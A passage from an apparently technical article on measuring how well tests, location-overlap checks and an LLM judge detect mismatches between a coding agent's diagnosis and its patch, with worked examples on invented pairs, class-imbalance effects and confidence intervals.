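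Some comparisons hold even when labels are uncertain. *Decided or Open?* examines which rankings of repair tools the available labels already settle, whatever the unlabelled patches turn out to be. The same reasoning applies to the Google judge if we treat the 34 patches on which raters disagreed as unlabelled. On the 81 unanimous patches, the judge was right on 71, and a program that rejected everything would be right on 46. The two differ on only 22 of the disputed patches, so the judge would stay ahead even if it were wrong on all 22. However, its accuracy could be anywhere from 62% to 91%.

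### Three kinds of metric on 200 invented pairs

The following comparison uses 200 invented pairs, 50 in each cell of the web shop table. Half the diagnoses are true and half the pairs are mismatched. The labels contain no errors, so any loss comes from the metrics.

The test-based metric uses a perfect test suite and flags every patch that fails. All 50 patches that follow a true diagnosis pass. The 50 symptom patches that depart from a true diagnosis fail, as do the 50 patches that follow a false diagnosis. Of the 50 that depart from a false diagnosis, half happen to fix the bug and pass.

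The location-overlap metric flags a pair when the patch edits none of the functions named in the diagnosis. We assume it flags 10% of matched pairs, because a sound repair can be in another function, and 60% of mismatched pairs. The 60% is loosely based on the PatchAgent failures that Wang, Basque and colleagues examined. After finding the correct line, the agent moved away from it in nine cases and stayed on it in six.

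We assume the judge catches 80% of mismatches, about the share that the best models caught in altered commit messages. We also assume it wrongly flags 10% of matched pairs with a true diagnosis and 40% of those with a false one. The second rate is higher because the judge sometimes objects to the diagnosis itself. The 40% is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

| | Perfect tests | Location overlap | Judge |
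|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: true diagnosis, matched | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Flagged: true diagnosis, mismatched | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Flagged: false diagnosis, matched | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Flagged: false diagnosis, mismatched | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The tests have the lowest MCC. Their result follows from the definition of the cells, while the results for location overlap and the judge depend heavily on the assumptions. Agents that often make the wrong change in the right place could plausibly edit a different function in only 20% of the mismatched patches, and the MCC for location overlap would then fall to 0.14. If the judge ignored whether the diagnosis was true and flagged only 10% of all matched pairs, its MCC would rise to 0.70.

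### The same metrics when mismatches are rare

Now suppose only 100 of 2,000 pairs (5%) are mismatched, which is at the upper end of the rough estimate for agents' pull requests. Half the diagnoses in each class are still true, and each metric still flags the same share of each cell.

| Metric | Precision, half mismatched | Precision, 5% mismatched | MCC, half mismatched | MCC, 5% mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
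| Perfect tests | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Location overlap | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Judge | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The judge has a slightly higher MCC than location overlap on the balanced set, but a lower one when there are 19 matched pairs for every mismatched one. The metrics themselves are unchanged, but with so many matched pairs, the judge's false alarms outweigh its better recall. About six of every seven pairs it flags as mismatched are actually matched.

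Recall and specificity stay the same in this example because the mix of true and false diagnoses within each class is unchanged. If 70% of the matched pairs had false diagnoses, about the share of false explanations that Tung and colleagues found, specificity would fall to 0.30 for the tests and 0.69 for the judge but stay at 0.90 for location overlap. Reporting results for each cell would let readers recalculate the scores for a different mix.

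Datasets can also be unbalanced in the other direction. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe 1,988 plausible patches from the repair tool PraPR, only 83 of which were correct. A program that rejected every patch would be 95.8% accurate. They also warn that a checker tested on small, template-based edits needs new tests before use on agents' patches, which can span several files.

### A recall measured on 50 mismatches

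A score from a small sample is also uncertain because of chance. Recall depends only on the mismatched pairs, so a set with thousands of pairs may still measure it poorly. One common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a recall *r* measured on *n* mismatches, its limits are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Gong and colleagues give such an interval for the share of pull requests that their score flags, which is 1.7% (1.6% to 1.9%). The interval is narrow because it is based on 23,247 pull requests. They don't give one for recall, which is based on only 23 detections among 42 mismatches. The interval calculated from those counts is 0.40 to 0.69, so the score may miss between 31% and 60% of mismatches, even before allowing for label errors.

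If a metric catches 40 of 50 mismatches, its recall is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.89. The interval should be wider if several pairs come from the same bug, because the metric is likely to catch or miss them together. A second metric that caught the same 40 and five more would have a recall of 0.90, but a two-sided sign test on the five differences gives *p* = 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. To measure a recall of 0.80 to within about five percentage points, researchers would need about 250 mismatches. At a natural mismatch rate of 5%, they would have to label about 5,000 pairs, which would take two annotators a combined 500 hours if each spent three minutes per pair.
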